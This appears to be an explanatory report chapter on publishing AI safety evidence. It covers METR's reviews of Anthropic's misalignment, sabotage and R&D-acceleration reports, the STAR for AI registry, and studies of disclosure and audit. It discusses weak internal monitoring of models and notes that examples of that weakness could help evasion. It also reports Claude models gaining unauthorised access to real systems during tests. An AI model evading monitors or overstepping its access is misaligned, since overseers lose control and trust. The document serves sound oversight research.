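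METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reader who only checked that Anthropic had given reasons would have missed the weak survey, though in METR's view, dismissing the conclusion because of the survey would have meant misjudging the risk.

### METR's review of the August report

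In August 2026 Anthropic published its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026). One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend could do great harm. Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that various kinds of misalignment are unlikely or would do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. An appendix describes Anthropic's internal monitoring. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in the previous report, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

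Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, describe their 20 October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

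The finding about monitoring is the most troubling for outsiders. Someone who read all 186 public pages carefully would still have overestimated the monitoring, because the evidence against it was elsewhere. Anthropic may not have intended this. The most revealing examples of weak monitoring are often the most useful to someone who wants to evade it, so a company that withholds details for security reasons will tend to make its defences look better than they are.

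The review is mainly evidence about whether Anthropic's reasons were sound. It is weaker evidence about whether the monitoring works, since the researchers read Anthropic's description of it and did not test it. Still, the examples that made the monitoring look bad are more credible because Anthropic had little reason to supply them.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. The lack of redactions applies only to the review, so it does not show that the public has seen all of the report METR reviewed.

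Five days earlier, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given Anthropic's general reasons for withholding information: some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead of publishing such information, Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, but Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before that arrangement and didn't have such access.

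### What a listing in the STAR registry shows

Few companies have an evaluator on the premises. A company with an AI product can more easily apply for a listing in the public registry that the Cloud Security Alliance describes in *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The scheme uses the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire based on the matrix in which a company explains how it implements the controls.

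| Listing | What is submitted | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | The questionnaire | No outside auditor |
| Level 1, "Valid-AI-ted" | The questionnaire | Software that uses a language model |
| Level 2 | The questionnaire, plus an ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate, both certificates, or a SOC 2 report | The same software for the questionnaire, and an outside auditor for the certificate or report |

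The public can see a company's STAR for AI listing, its level, any badge and the assurance information published there. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the auditor who did the Level 2 certification audit must submit the certificate, which makes it harder for a company to post a doctored one. The Alliance announced that Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk had already posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates when it launched the scheme. Level 2 began on 20 November 2025, according to the Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*.

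SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) describes the automated check as a quality check on the information in a self-assessment. Such software can spot a vague or missing answer, but it checks only what the company wrote. If the shop stated clearly that its assistant could refund only the signed-in customer's orders, it could earn a good score even if the payment software had no such limit.

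Level 2 better supports the claim that controls exist, but a reader should still check what the auditor examined. The Cloud Security Alliance says an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a management system exists. A buyer worried about refunds would need to know whether the auditor also tested the company's answers on access control.

How much a listing should reassure a buyer depends on how easily a careless company could get one. Suppose half of all companies are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones and 60% of the careless ones publish a self-assessment. The probability that a listed company is careful is then:

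(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57

That is barely better than the 50% a buyer would have assumed without the listing. If 80% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones could pass an outside audit, an audited company would have an 89% chance of being careful. These percentages are invented to illustrate why two badges in the same registry can deserve very different amounts of trust.

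### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, a researcher who works with METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. AI companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Publication also lets outside scientists examine the evidence, and they have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees do. It also opens evaluators to criticism, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

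Smaller projects also benefit from publishing their documentation. Outsiders can find the wrong ISO references in UGAF-ITS and the contradictory entry on human resources in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping because both teams published enough detail to check.

The usual argument for secrecy, that details help attackers, is stronger for some controls than for others. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. The shop's refund limits nearly meet that standard, because knowing that the software compares customer numbers doesn't help a thief pass the comparison. A filter that blocks suspicious phrases would not meet it, because a thief who had the list could avoid those phrases. The shop can safely publish how its refund limits work, but it should withhold the wording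 of the 51 test attacks that got past them.

Competition is another reason for secrecy. When Anthropic redacted evidence from a later METR assessment, it said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down, so the redaction could serve a safety purpose as well as protect the company's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell from the redacted document which motive mattered more.

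ISO and IEC sell their standards to fund their work, while taxpayers fund NIST's catalogue, which anyone can read for free. So someone who wants to check a crosswalk against ISO/IEC 42001 has to buy the standard or trust a summary. The charge is minor for a large company but discourages students, journalists and small firms, who might otherwise notice mistakes. ISO and IEC could publish the wording of the controls and charge only for the guidance, though they would probably lose some sales.

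### Publishing part of the evidence

The shop could publish its decisions, reasons, test totals and remaining risks, and keep the attack texts in a technical annex for auditors and its payment provider. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. An auditor who read the annex a year later could use the hash to confirm that it was the original, though the hash wouldn't show whether the tests were any good.

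Another compromise is to let a trusted outsider read the restricted material in confidence. For its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the redactions changed the argument.

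Confidentiality also limits checking inside the evaluator. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer colleagues can check the most sensitive work for mistakes.

Evaluators can also tell readers what information is missing from a report and whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states near the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader who trusts METR can therefore largely ignore the redactions.

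METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In November, METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, disclose that the redactions mattered, and list the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. But readers would most want to see evidence that is open to interpretation, and the evaluators reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

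The same assessment showed that a summary can be accurate and still leave the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

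The range of an estimate matters when a company has promised to act at a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could have suspected this if Anthropic had published the range of its estimate.

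### Whether documents change trust or behaviour

Studies of other kinds of disclosure suggest what to expect from published AI controls. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards, the descriptions that developers post alongside AI models on Hugging Face. Developers often filled in the section on training but tended to neglect those on limitations and evaluation. The researchers then added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, which was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. Documentation may therefore encourage people to use a model, but downloads don't show whether anyone read the card or used the model more safely.

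Seals of approval can attract untrustworthy companies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman compared safety data for websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe did little checking, so its seal appealed to sites that lacked a good reputation of their own. A competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements did better. These findings are a reason to be wary of any badge that a company can earn by describing itself, though they don't show that STAR has the same problem.

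Restaurant hygiene grades are a useful test of whether disclosure improves safety itself. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurant windows in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the fall in illness with better data and did not confirm it. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Restaurants may well have become better at passing inspections without reducing illness.

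Preparing files for an outsider also recently helped a company find an incident it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. This is a single case with no comparison, but other companies could plausibly benefit in the same way, because people who assemble a file for an outsider have to ask whether it is complete.

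### When paperwork replaces protection

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual that produces comfort instead of scrutiny. As audits spread through British public services, auditors increasingly examined organisations' internal control systems and paid less attention to the work those systems were supposed to control. Some organisations kept audit paperwork separate from their real work, so the audit changed little, while others reshaped the work to suit the auditor, which could make it worse.

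Controls for AI are easy to criticize in this way. The shop could hold a review meeting every quarter, fill in every field of its selection record and answer a long questionnaire without ever building the refund limits. The paperwork might even take up the time a programmer needed to build those limits.

Gyges (2026) makes a similar charge about evaluators in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, so placing METR's staff inside the company would create an appearance of oversight. The point about authority is hard to answer, since a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. The point about closeness is also fair, although METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, only access and usage credits, according to its *Our current approach to assessing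 risks of loss of control*. But METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate", which a purely ceremonial reviewer would hardly have done, and Anthropic let that review appear when it could have vetoed it.

The best answer to Power is that other people can try to disprove a specific written claim. METR could object to the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had written up the survey. If companies published nothing, outsiders would find it even harder to tell which ones are careful.

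Published documentation gives outsiders useful evidence only if it makes claims that would embarrass the organisation if they were proved wrong. For example, the shop states that 51 of 200 attacks succeeded despite the refund limits. An outside tester could repeat the attacks and might find that 120 succeed. A promise to take "appropriate steps" is too vague for anyone to refute. The shop could also publish the conditions under which it promised to reopen each decision, and report every year whether any of them had occurred.

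Even specific documents can be wrong for months before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses an eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and revises its earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. Until then, outsiders who relied on the earlier rating had too much confidence in the classifier. They learned of the mistake because Anthropic looked again and published what it found.
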